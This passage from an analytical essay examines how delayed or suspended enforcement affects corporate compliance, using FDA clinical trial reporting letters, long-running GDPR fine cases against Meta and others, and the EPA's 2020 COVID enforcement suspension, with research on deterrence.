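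Like the FDA's limits on food contaminants, the exemption was an agency's interpretation of the law, so it reassured firms more than a failure to enforce would. But the interpretation failed because two outsiders challenged it, not because the agencies changed their minds. A firm that relies on an agency's reading of a statute therefore also has to consider whether a court would accept it.

The ruling established that the sponsors had a duty to report results, but it did not make the FDA pursue them, and none has paid a fine for failing to report. Seife and Lurie had also asked the court to compel the agencies to issue noncompliance notices, but *Transparency advocates win victory for public access to clinical trial data* (2020), published by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which Lurie leads, announced a victory only on the exemption. *The Lost Decade* (2021), an article in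 The American Journal of Managed Care, argued that the decision would have less practical effect if the government did not enforce it.

### From a private letter to a fine

The FDA enforces the reporting duty in three steps:

1. It sends a preliminary notice, or pre-notice, asking the sponsor to fix a possible breach within 30 days. It had sent 232 of these since 2013, according to an April 2026 count in FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*.
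2. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, the FDA can issue a notice of noncompliance, which is a public finding that the sponsor broke the law. It had issued eight by April 2026, the first of them in 2021.
3. If the sponsor still has not acted after another 30 days, the FDA can seek a fine. It can also ask a court for an injunction or pursue a criminal prosecution. The penalty column in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* was still empty in July 2026.

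In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). If both were formal notices, the total is at least ten.

The FDA moves slowly between these steps. For the seven notice recipients whose dates it has published, the gap between the pre-notice and the public notice ranged from about nine months to just over two years. The FDA says it gives sponsors time if they are working on the problem.

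Campaigners at Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) petitioned the FDA in 2023 to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored formal notices. The FDA (2024) refused both requests, citing *Heckler v. Chaney* as the basis for its discretion over enforcement. It explained that staff must check non-public documents to tell whether the law covers a trial, and that a fine can require a hearing and two rounds of appeal. But it agreed to publish its pre-notices, which until December 2023 had gone only to the recipients.

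The lack of enforcement here comes partly from a shortage of staff and partly from a priority list. The 2007 act gave the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder, new duties but no new money (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021, *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*).

### Whether the letters worked

Most sponsors submitted their missing trial results after the FDA sent them a letter called a pre-notice. Ramachandran and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain the 57 pre-notices the FDA had sent by April 2021. By that August, more than 90% of the recipients had submitted the results, typically about three weeks after the letter. In *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* (December 2023), FDA commissioner Califf reported a similar success rate for more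 than 100 pre-notices and said the FDA had resolved all five formal notices issued by then. The FDA had closed a sixth case by July 2026.

These figures suggest that a reminder can work without a fine. But the recipients may have been easy cases, either because they would have reported soon anyway or because reporting took little effort.

The timing is evidence against the first possibility, that these sponsors would have reported anyway. Some overdue results arrive without prompting, but half of the sponsors that reported did so within about three weeks of receiving a letter, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, examined 32 cases for UAEM and found that sponsors reported sooner when the FDA wrote to them sooner. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because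 some of the correlation would appear even if the letters had no effect. A sponsor that had already reported would not have received a letter.

It is harder to rule out that the recipients found reporting easy. The FDA sends a pre-notice only after its staff have checked that the law appears to cover the trial, so it probably avoids the most disputable cases. FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* lists mostly small drug companies, many of which will need the agency's approval for a product. But the FDA says it prioritizes sponsors that often break the rules, which should make its cases harder. Curtin and colleagues doubt that it follows its priorities closely, because they judged that only 22% of the pre-notices concerned trials that closely met its criteria.

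A pre-notice also warns sponsors of daily fines and possible prosecution, so it is more than a reminder, but some sponsors still did not report. Acceleron, a drug company, took no action on its July 2020 pre-notice until the FDA issued a public notice nine months later, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance*. The company had already published the results in a journal in 2019, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*, so the remaining work was probably modest. Acceleron and the next two sponsors to receive public notices all reported within a month.

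So the letters very likely caused many recipients to report, partly because of the threat behind them. They had little visible effect on non-recipients. Long and Fox compared on-time reporting before and after Acceleron's notice in April 2021 and found that it rose from 40.7% to 42.3%. The increase was statistically significant but small, and the share then fell in 2022.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent automated messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. These messages were closer to pure reminders than the pre-notices were. Staff did not review each case, so this group should include many more hard cases. If the recipients respond as those of the pre-notices did, around 2,700 missing results will appear. A much lower number would be evidence that the earlier success depended on whom the FDA chose to notify or how seriously those recipients took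 the threat.

DeVito welcomed the messages and told Undark, "You don't need to threaten to sue them". But he worried that they would be a one-off.

### Why some sponsors reported and others did not

Many sponsors reported on time without receiving a letter. The best-supported explanation is that large companies had staff whose job was to report results. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, written when he ran the FDA's drug centre, Tidmarsh attributes large companies' better record to their established regulatory affairs departments. This fits the large advantage that DeVito and colleagues found for experienced sponsors. Once a company has made reporting routine, it may never weigh the chance of a fine for each trial.

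Companies also need the FDA to approve their products. When they apply, they must certify that they have met the reporting rules, and a false certificate is a separate offence. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) examined trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs. Only 10% of the trials that predated the 2007 act had reported results on ClinicalTrials.gov, compared with all 41 that fell under it. However, those 41 trials supported successful products, so their sponsors had little reason to withhold the results.

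Funders have some leverage over universities. The NIH can withhold grants from researchers who do not report trial results, although Ramachandran and colleagues noted in 2021 that it had historically declined to take enforcement action on its own. Federal auditors criticised the NIH in 2022, and it has since sent over 300 letters to the institutions it funds. Tidmarsh reports that after the 2017 rule, reporting improved particularly among NIH-funded studies. Medical journals have had less influence on whether results are reported. Since 2005 leading journals have required authors to register trials in advance, but that does not oblige them to post results.

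Reputation probably matters too, since a notice of noncompliance stays on the public record even after the sponsor fixes the problem. The evidence that public trackers improve compliance is weaker. DeVito's group has named every overdue trial on its tracker since 2018, and the rate of on-time reporting stayed flat over the following years. Compliance might have been worse without the tracker, but no study here separates its effect from those of other factors.

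The sponsors that did not report seem to have had quite different reasons. Till Bruckner, a researcher who campaigns for trial transparency, told Undark that listed companies have an incentive to hide results that make their products look less safe or effective. He also described companies that dropped a product for commercial reasons, academics who moved to another laboratory without writing up their work, and researchers who thought a small or negative study was not worth posting. The first group resembles the amoral calculator, and the others the incompetent organisation. A letter may be enough to get results from a researcher who forgot, but a company with a damaging result to hide has more reason to wait and see whether the FDA will ever collect a fine.

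## European data protection cases that took years

Unlike the FDA, European privacy regulators impose large fines, but companies have paid very little of the money. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has fined big technology companies more than €4 billion since 2020. By February 2026 it had collected €17.5 million, because all but two of its completed investigations had run into lengthy court challenges, according to The Star's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026). The fines come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches.

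### How a cross-border case works

A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one regulator, its lead authority, in the country where it has its EU head office. For most of the American technology giants, that country is Ireland. The arrangement spares companies a separate investigation in every country, but a case has to pass through several stages:

1. A person complains to a national regulator, which passes the complaint to the lead authority.
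2. The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision.
3. Regulators in the other countries concerned can object to the draft. If they and the lead authority cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, where the national regulators sit together, settles the dispute.
4. The lead authority issues a final decision, which the company can challenge in court.

These cases are slow partly because each regulator follows its own country's procedures, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. Companies can also go to court before a case is finished. In 2018 a user complained that Facebook would not give him access to personal data in one of its data warehouses. The Irish regulator produced a draft decision in October 2025, with a possible fine of up to €430 million, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, challenged the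 draft. The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026) reports that the Irish High Court rejected the challenge in May 2026. By then the complaint was about eight years old, and the regulator had still not made a final decision.

Disagreements between regulators prolong cases and give companies more to litigate. Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp, which Meta owns, between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about how it handled their data. Other regulators objected, and in 2021 the European Data Protection Board made Ireland raise the fine to €225 million (UNN, *EU's top court allows WhatsApp to appeal multi-million privacy fines*). WhatsApp sued the Board, but a lower EU court held that it had no right to do so. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) reversed that ruling in February 2026, so more than four years of litigation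 had settled only whether WhatsApp could bring the case.

### Facebook's transfers to the United States

The longest-running case began in June 2013, when Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States. Edward Snowden had just revealed how much of this data American intelligence agencies could search. EU law allows these transfers only if the data stays adequately protected. The regulator declined to investigate because the European Commission had decided in 2000 that American companies in the Safe Harbour scheme met that standard. Schrems went to court, and in October 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision. Facebook, like the drug companies that relied on the HHS exemption, had official approval until an outsider challenged it.

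Facebook said it relied largely on another legal basis, standard contractual clauses, and Schrems revised his complaint. These clauses are EU-approved terms that oblige the recipient to protect the data. The Irish regulator doubted that they were valid, and in 2016 it asked the Irish High Court to refer the question to the Court of Justice. Facebook appealed the referral to Ireland's Supreme Court and lost in 2019. In July 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the clauses, but ruled that companies could not rely on them if the law of the receiving country made adequate protection impossible. It also struck down Privacy Shield, the scheme that had replaced Safe Harbour in 2016.

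The Irish regulator opened a new inquiry in August 2020. According to the Data Protection Commission (2023), the Irish High Court halted it until May 2021 while related legal challenges were pending. In its draft decision of July 2022, the regulator found the transfers unlawful and proposed to suspend them, but not to fine Meta. The other regulators agreed that Meta had broken the law. Four of the 47 also wanted a fine, which the Irish regulator considered disproportionate. The Board agreed with the four, and in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine under the GDPR. It also ordered Meta to suspend future transfers within five months.

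| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to investigate and first court case | June 2013 to October 2015 | 2 years 3 months |
| Revised complaint and second court case | October 2015 to July 2020 | 4 years 9 months |
| Irish inquiry, up to the draft decision | July 2020 to July 2022 | 2 years |
| Objections, the Board's ruling and the final decision | July 2022 to May 2023 | 10 months |

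About seven of the ten years were therefore spent arguing over what the law allowed. The fine punished Meta only for transfers after the July 2020 ruling, so it came just under three years after the penalised breach began. That is slow, but the ten-year figure overstates how long the regulator took to punish a clear breach.

Meta took the rule into account, but throughout the decade it kept sending data to the United States, which is what Schrems had complained about. It adopted an updated version of the clauses in 2021, added further safeguards, and warned investors in 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe.

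The delay benefited Meta in some ways. It owed no fine for the first seven years of transfers. Matheson's *EU-US Data Transfers Back in the Spotlight Following Record €1.2bn Fine* gives 12 October 2023 as the deadline for suspending them, and in July 2023 the European Commission approved a new legal framework under which Meta could continue. But the delay also exposed Meta to a much larger penalty. The Irish regulator could not impose fines in 2013. By 2023 it could fine Meta up to 4% of its turnover, and the company's annual revenue had grown from about $8 billion to about $117 billion. Even so, the €1.2 billion fine was only about 1% of that revenue.

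Meta could also have misjudged the risk by watching only its lead authority, which opposed a fine throughout. A company's risk of penalties under the GDPR depends partly on the strictest regulators elsewhere in Europe.

### Fines that remain in court

Meta called the fine unjustified and said it would appeal, ITPro reported in *Meta to fight “unjustified” record $1.3 billion GDPR fine*. Meta's action against the Board's decision then waited at the EU's General Court while the higher court decided whether WhatsApp could sue. The February 2026 ruling allowed Meta's appeal to proceed, according to Newman (2026) in *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*. Nearly three years after the fine, the EU courts had not yet considered whether it was lawful. At least ten similar appeals were pending, almost all about Meta.

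Other companies' cases have also stalled. Ireland's data protection regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024. *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that two years later the country's Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal on preliminary issues in the company's challenge. In April 2025 the regulator fined TikTok €530 million for giving engineers in China access to European users' data and ordered it to suspend the transfers. TikTok denies any breach, and in November 2025 it won a stay of the orders until the court decides its case, according to *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (The Irish Times, 2026).

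An appeal therefore benefits even a company that expects to lose, because it postpones the payment. Having an order suspended may benefit the company much more, because it can continue the disputed business in the meantime.

### What websites did when the law arrived

Most companies had to decide how seriously to take the GDPR long before these cases produced results. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology vendors, such as advertising networks and audience-measurement services, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. Many of these vendors collect visitors' data, so each one can add to a site's legal risk. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites cut the average number of vendors they used for EU visitors by 15%, from about 14 to 12.

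No regulator had yet fined anyone under the GDPR, so the sites were reacting to the law and its threatened penalties. Johnson and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), that websites facing greater potential penalties dropped more vendors, as the expected-penalty model predicts.

MediaPost's *Fruit Of GDPR*, which covered an early draft of the study, reported that the cut had eroded slightly. In the published version, Johnson and colleagues found that the cut had disappeared overall by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

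Websites may have relaxed once they saw that no fines were coming. The persistence among advertising vendors fits this explanation, because those vendors were the most likely to attract a case. But some sites may have dropped vendors as a precaution and restored them after signing new contracts or adding a consent banner. A vendor count cannot distinguish between these explanations, since a site can use many vendors lawfully.

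### Consent banners

Consent banners are a more direct test, because researchers can compare their design with the law. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK in September 2019, while EU law still applied there. They wrote software to record the banners supplied by the five most popular banner companies and captured them on 680 sites. A banner met their minimum standard if it passed three tests:

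- Visitors had to consent through a clear act, such as clicking a button. About a third of sites failed this test, and some treated merely visiting the page as consent.
- Rejecting all tracking had to take no more clicks than accepting it. Only 12.6% of sites passed, and half had no "reject all" button.
- The banner could not have optional boxes already ticked. Some 56% of sites had them.

Only 11.8% of sites passed all three. Nouwens and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on compliance because they did not check other requirements, such as whether the information was clear. However, the five suppliers covered only about 58% of the UK market for such banners, and the researchers could not rule out errors in their software.

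In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject all" button from the first page of a consent banner raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The participants were few, mostly students, and lived in the United States, but the effect was large. A site that earns money from tracking therefore had a clear incentive to use an unlawful banner without the button until somebody objected.

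Banners have since improved. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, used web archives to reconstruct the banners of 11,364 websites in 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share that let visitors both accept and reject tracking rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. The archives missed roughly half of all banners, so the increase is more reliable than the exact percentages.

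The improvement looks smaller on stricter measures. Dimova and colleagues counted a reject option even if visitors had to click through to find it. They also cite a later cross-country study by Nouwens and others, in which only 15% of consent banners met minimum requirements. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) studied 97,000 sites popular in the EU in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*. They estimated that 65.4% of the sites with a reject option probably collected data from people who had used it. Websites may have fixed mainly the problems that regulators can easily see.

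Regulators seem to have caused some of the visible improvement. After the French regulator fined Google and Facebook on 31 December 2021 for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, Dimova and colleagues found 16% more French sites compliant in March 2022, and another 22% by September. They saw no similar rise after the regulator published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or after its grace period ended in March 2021. This is good evidence of general deterrence, the effect of a penalty on parties other than the one penalised. The French regulator could act quickly because cookies come under a separate EU law, so it did not have to go through the Irish regulator.

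Fines do not fully explain compliance, though. Denmark had the highest share of banners with a reject option in 2024, at 61%, although Dimova and colleagues list no fines there. Across countries, compliance was more closely correlated with published guidance (r = 0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (r = 0.42). The correlations cover only 23 countries, and countries where people care more about privacy may have both more active regulators and more compliant websites. One of the paper's five authors also works for the French regulator.

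Private pressure had an effect too. In May 2021 noyb, a campaign group that Schrems founded, sent warnings and draft complaints to about 500 websites that used cookie banners from the supplier OneTrust. Site owners had fixed about 42% of the problems by August. As with the FDA's pre-notices, many recipients acted after a letter about their own breach, without waiting for a fine.

### An experiment on delayed punishment

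None of this evidence isolates the effect of delay, because slow enforcement is usually also uncertain. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2021) reports a controlled experiment in which participants could misbehave at the risk of punishment. The experiment varied how soon people learned whether they would be punished, and how soon the punishment followed.

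Buckenmaier and colleagues found a U-shaped relationship between delay and deterrence, whereas the expected-penalty model predicts that deterrence weakens steadily as punishment moves further away. People misbehaved least, and were least likely to reoffend, when they learned whether they would be punished and received any punishment immediately, or when both the news and the punishment came as late as possible. A plausible reason is that people dislike having a possible punishment hanging over them, so the prospect of a long wait without knowing also deters them.

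This is a surprising result from one experiment, so it needs replication. Field trials of swift punishment have given mixed results. In an early trial of Hawaii's HOPE programme, which gave people on probation a short jail stay soon after each violation, participants had far fewer new arrests. A later trial at four sites elsewhere in the United States found no overall reduction. HOPE made punishment more certain as well as faster, so neither trial tested delay alone.

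The result probably applies to companies only in part. Companies don't feel worry as people do, and the managers who chose to break a rule may have left before the case ends. A finance department is also more likely than a volunteer in an experiment to discount a future fine. However, directors and investors may dislike an open investigation enough to pay to end it. If the experiment applies, the GDPR has produced one of the weaker arrangements for the largest companies, since they learn the size of the fine years before they have to pay it. Operators of smaller websites who have never heard from a regulator are closer to the condition in which people wait a long time without knowing the outcome, but many of them probably don't think about the risk.

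### New deadlines from 2027

The European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) sets time limits for cross-border cases to speed up the regulators' part of the process. A regulator that receives a valid complaint has six weeks to pass it to the lead authority. Once that authority confirms that it is responsible for the case, it has 15 months to submit a draft decision to the other regulators. It can extend this deadline once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex. Straightforward cases have a 12-month limit. The lead authority must also send the other regulators a summary of the main issues within three months, so that disagreements come up early.

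Under the regulation, an authority's steps and decisions remain valid even when they are late, so a company cannot escape a fine on the grounds that the authority was slow. This matches the Court of Justice's answer to France in 1971. But a court must take missed deadlines into account when a complainant argues that the authority has failed to handle a complaint. If the lead authority overruns an extended deadline, another regulator that had warned of an urgent need to act can also take provisional measures in its own country.

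The regulation came into force on 1 January 2026, but the new deadlines cover only investigations opened and complaints lodged after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*. A complaint lodged that month might not lead to a draft decision until autumn 2028, or autumn 2029 with an extension.

The deadlines in the new rules would have made a large difference to the 2018 complaint about access to Facebook data, which took about seven years to reach a draft decision. They would have made little difference to the transfers case, because the Irish inquiry took 23 months from opening to draft decision, including the period when the court had halted it, and the new rules allow up to 27. The rules also set no time limit for the courts, where most of Ireland's €4 billion in fines is held up.

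## US pollution rules and the 2020 suspension of enforcement

In the spring of 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told American factories in writing which breaches it would generally leave unpunished, whereas European websites had to guess how strictly regulators would enforce the GDPR. The EPA enforces federal limits on air and water pollution, and it relies heavily on companies to measure and report their own emissions. It suspended most penalties for failing to do so. Several researchers have examined how polluters responded. Others had already studied the opposite situation, in which a regulator fines one polluter and the rest find out.

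### What the EPA promised not to punish

The oil industry had asked for leniency. On 20 March 2020 the president of the American Petroleum Institute, a lobby group, wrote to President Trump about "non-essential" obligations such as routine testing, as Nost, Breseman and colleagues recount in *More Permission to Pollute*. Six days later Susan Bodine, the EPA's head of enforcement, issued a memo titled *COVID-19 Implications for EPA’s Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (2020). She wrote that the agency did not generally expect to penalise companies for missing routine monitoring, sampling, laboratory analysis, equipment tests, staff training or reports, on these conditions:

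- The company had made every effort to comply, but the pandemic had made it impracticable.
- It limited the effects of the breach and returned to compliance as soon as possible.
- It recorded what it had missed, when, and how the pandemic was responsible.
- The EPA agreed that the pandemic was the cause.

A company that skipped a test was relying on officials to accept its explanation later. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020) reports that the EPA told members of Congress it would check these explanations case by case after the pandemic.

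Bodine was less lenient about pollution itself. If a plant exceeded its limits, the EPA would take the pandemic into account but did not promise to waive the penalty. A company whose pollution controls failed had to notify regulators as quickly as possible. The policy did not cover crimes or accidental spills. The agency stated in *Frequent Questions About the Temporary COVID-19 Enforcement Policy* that it had not waived any environmental requirements or authorised anyone to exceed a pollution limit.

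So the EPA had announced that it was suspending penalties, but it left the duties in place. For some breaches, though, this was little different from suspending the duties themselves. The EPA promised to apply the policy to breaches from the suspension period even after the suspension ended. It also did not generally plan to make companies catch up on monitoring required more often than every three months. A plant with a good excuse for missing its April samples would probably never have to make up for them.

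The promise covered only the EPA's own enforcement. Most states run federal pollution programmes under their own laws, and they could still penalise breaches that the EPA did not. Nine states sued the agency in May 2020, arguing that it had exceeded its authority by effectively waiving enforcement, but they planned to drop the case if the policy ended by 31 August. In June Bodine announced that it would end on that date, explaining that states were relaxing their lockdowns. The EPA later declined to extend the policy even though infections were rising in most states, because it expected companies to have adapted by then. The suspension, which Bodine had backdated to 13 March, lasted less than six months.

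### Pollution near factories

Persico and Johnson (2021), in *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared the change in fine-particle pollution after the memo in counties with many industrial polluters to the change in counties with few. They counted polluters using the Toxic Release Inventory, an EPA database of about 21,800 sites that release toxic chemicals. The top third of counties had at least six such sites. If lockdowns reduced traffic pollution by the same amount everywhere, that reduction would cancel out in the comparison.

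They found that pollution rose by 11.8% in the counties with many sites, relative to other counties. Their earlier working paper, *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (2020), put the increase at 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre, based on daily readings from late February to late April 2020.

The pandemic affected some counties more than others, which makes it hard to isolate the memo's effect. Persico and Johnson adjusted for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled, measured with mobile phone data, but those data don't show how much a factory is producing. If plants in industrial counties kept running while offices and shops elsewhere closed, the air in those counties would have become worse relative to other counties even if every plant complied as carefully as before. The working paper also doesn't list weather among the adjustments for its pollution estimate, although weather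 can change particle levels from one day to the next. And the number of sites in a county doesn't show which of them, if any, relied on the memo.

Persico and Johnson also linked the extra pollution to 53% more COVID-19 cases and 10.6% more deaths. These estimates are less reliable than the one for pollution because they changed considerably between versions of the study. Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases* reported a version with 39% more cases and 19% more deaths. The pollution estimate stayed between 9% and 14% in all versions, including the one described in Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*. Andrew Wheeler, who then ran the EPA, rejected the research.

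A smaller study did not find an increase. *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared two pairs of Californian counties and found that fine-particle levels in the refinery county stayed at their 2009–2019 average. Chang and Zhang's team had expected the lockdown to clean the air, so they suggest that refineries may have taken advantage of the memo. But research they cite found that particle levels in Los Angeles did not fall below those of previous years either. The unchanged level is therefore weak evidence that refineries polluted more, though two pairs of counties are too few to rule that out.

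The government shutdown of winter 2018–19 provides a cleaner test because it did not coincide with a pandemic. A budget dispute sent many federal employees home for 35 days, including EPA staff. Ruohao Zhang and colleagues found that coal-fired power plants emitted more particles per day during the shutdown, according to Penn State, where Zhang works. They detected no increase in sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides. Power plants monitor those two gases continuously, so officials would have found a record of any increase when they returned. This suggests that some plants relaxed their controls within weeks, but only where they were unlikely to be caught. It also makes Persico and Johnson's result more believable.

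### Tests and reports that never arrived

The memo applied most directly to monitoring and reporting, so any effect should be easiest to see there. Nost and colleagues, who belong to a group that tracks federal environmental data, compared EPA records for March and April 2020 with the same months in earlier years. Companies ran about 2,000 fewer smokestack emissions tests than in 2019, a 40% drop. Reported breaches of water pollution limits fell 20%, from about 25,000 to 20,000.

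Some of the fall in reported breaches may have been real, because many plants had closed or cut production. But companies report most breaches themselves, and many had stopped reporting. Only 325 facilities told the EPA that the pandemic had prevented them from filing their water pollution reports, while another 16,550 filed late or not at all. Some of the 16,550 may have been relying on the policy without telling anyone, because Bodine's memo allowed companies to keep their records in-house if the pandemic made reporting impracticable. The first number therefore does not show that industry had hardly used the policy, although Bodine cited it as a sign of that.

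However, many of them would probably have missed the deadline anyway. The number of late and missing reports was higher than in only two of the previous three years. SkyTruth's *EPA’s temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* (2022) also concludes that companies reported less. Neither analysis can distinguish firms that took advantage of the suspension from those whose laboratory had closed.

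### What one fine does to other mills

Paper mills provide some of the best evidence on what happens when a regulator does impose penalties. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large American mills, which had to report their water pollution every month. The mills' records from 1988 to 1996 contained 423 violations and 24 fines averaging $48,000. Shimshack and Ward estimated how a mill's chance of a violation changed after the regulator fined any mill in the same state.

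In the year after a mill was fined, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% among mills across the state. The fined mill did not improve significantly more than the others, so most of the effect came from what all the mills learned about their regulator from the fine. Shimshack and Ward call this the regulator's reputation, a form of general deterrence. An EPA review of the wider research also found strong support for general deterrence in environmental enforcement.

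The effect of a fine faded quickly. In the second year, the estimated reduction in violations was only about 27% and no longer statistically significant. Inspections also reduced violations, but only for about a year. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect, although there were only 44 of them. The FDA's letters to trial sponsors seem to have worked better, but they asked each recipient to submit an overdue report, whereas Shimshack and Ward measured whether mills avoided new violations.

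Regulators took more than five months on average to fine a mill, while unusually bad periods at a mill seemed to last no more than about three months. This makes it less likely that violations fell after a fine only because a bad period had ended anyway. To check whether mills responded to fines by under-reporting their pollution, Shimshack and Ward compared the violations mills reported with and without an inspector present, and found no significant difference. However, the study includes only 24 fines, imposed by just eight of the 23 authorities.

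Mills complied most of the time even without these fines. On average, a mill exceeded its limit for a given pollutant at a given pipe in about 1.2% of months, so a 64% reduction from that level would bring the rate to about 0.4%. Regulators imposed only about one fine for every 18 violations, so the expected penalty would have been a rather weak threat unless a mill also feared bad publicity or a worse relationship with its regulator.

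### What companies know about each other's penalties

Shimshack and Ward assume that managers notice penalties against other firms and revise their estimate of the risk. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked managers directly. They chose eight serious cases that the EPA had publicised in 2000, including one in which a Denver electroplating executive was sentenced to 12 months in jail after 56 warnings about discharging metals into the sewers. They then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 firms in the same industries and regions. About 80% of those they contacted agreed to take part.

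Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry. Although 89% could remember at least one fine against another company, the median respondent recalled just eight anywhere in the country over the past year or two, whereas Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. When told about the case and asked how large the fine might be, 68% of those who guessed gave a figure about a tenth of the actual amount.

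Even so, 63% of the firms said they had acted in response to a penalty against another company. Most of these firms had reviewed their environmental programmes, and about a third of all the firms had installed new equipment. Respondents who could describe a specific case were more likely to have acted. But respondents who saw a higher risk of violators being caught and fined were not significantly more likely to have acted. If penalties worked mainly by raising the perceived risk, they should have been.

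Thornton and colleagues offer two explanations. First, most firms already intend to comply, but a busy unit may neglect a procedure or misunderstand a rule, and news of another company's penalty reminds managers to check that their own procedures are working. Second, when a firm has spent money to comply, penalties reassure it that its competitors are not saving money by cheating. Respondents often expressed disapproval of the offenders, and 85% thought the penalty in their industry's case was reasonable. Most of the others who gave an opinion thought it was too lenient.

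The evidence that penalties serve as a reminder is better than the evidence that they reassure compliant firms. Firms reported checking their procedures after hearing about a penalty, but nobody tested whether compliant firms would have cut corners if they had heard of no penalties. The survey relied on firms' own accounts, and a manager talking to a researcher has reason to exaggerate how conscientious the company is. Careful managers may also be more likely both to remember cases and to act on them, in which case the news itself might have had little effect.

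Other surveys suggest that routine contact with regulators matters more than individual penalties. Oregon's environmental regulator, DEQ, found that 38% of companies had made changes in the previous three years after hearing about its inspections, compared with 14% after hearing about penalties against other firms. In *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers at electroplating and chemical plants and found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any single penalty. Managers assumed that rules came with consequences and did not keep track of each case.

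### How compliance wears down

This general assumption helps explain why most firms keep complying for a time after penalties stop. A manager who does not know how many companies were fined last year will not notice at once that the number has fallen to zero. The plant has also already paid for its treatment equipment, and its environmental staff usually see it as their job to keep it running. Neighbours and state inspectors may still complain if the staff stop running it.

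Companies are probably quickest to neglect tasks that they must keep paying for and that nobody checks. They can skip a smokestack test or run their particle filters less without dismantling anything. Finding and repairing methane leaks is this kind of work, and in August 2020 the Trump administration removed the federal requirements for oil and gas sites to do it. *Rapid Increases in Methane Concentrations Following August 2020 Suspension* (Du, Ru and Almond, 2024) used satellite readings to compare oil and gas sites with areas that had none, and found a large and prompt increase in emissions at the sites. Unlike the March memo, this change ended the duty, so emissions probably rose more than they would if an agency merely stopped collecting fines.

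Compliance may wear down more slowly where it depends on the example of other firms. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of people would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along with it as long as the 5% were caught. If this rule of thumb is roughly right, compliance could look stable for years after enforcement stopped, then fall quickly once firms realised that their competitors were getting away with violations. The paper mill results are consistent with the start of this process, because mills seemed to give a fine less weight within about two years.

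The 2020 suspension was too short to show whether this happens. Companies soon knew when it would end, and they had to be ready to justify each breach. A firm that dismissed its monitoring staff in April would have needed them again in September. An agency that stops enforcing without announcing an end date gives firms more reason to cut spending on compliance, and they may be unable to comply promptly if enforcement resumes.

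Poor data would make a longer decline hard to detect. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, only about 70% of facilities with water discharge permits have complete enough records in the national database for the EPA to track their compliance. The same gaps would make it harder to measure how firms have responded to more recent changes in federal enforcement. If the EPA stops penalising companies for missing reports, recorded violations may fall even as pollution rises. Researchers then have to rely on measurements that companies do not control, such as satellite readings and public air monitors, which rarely show which plant broke its permit.

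## The US TikTok law and the letters promising no liability

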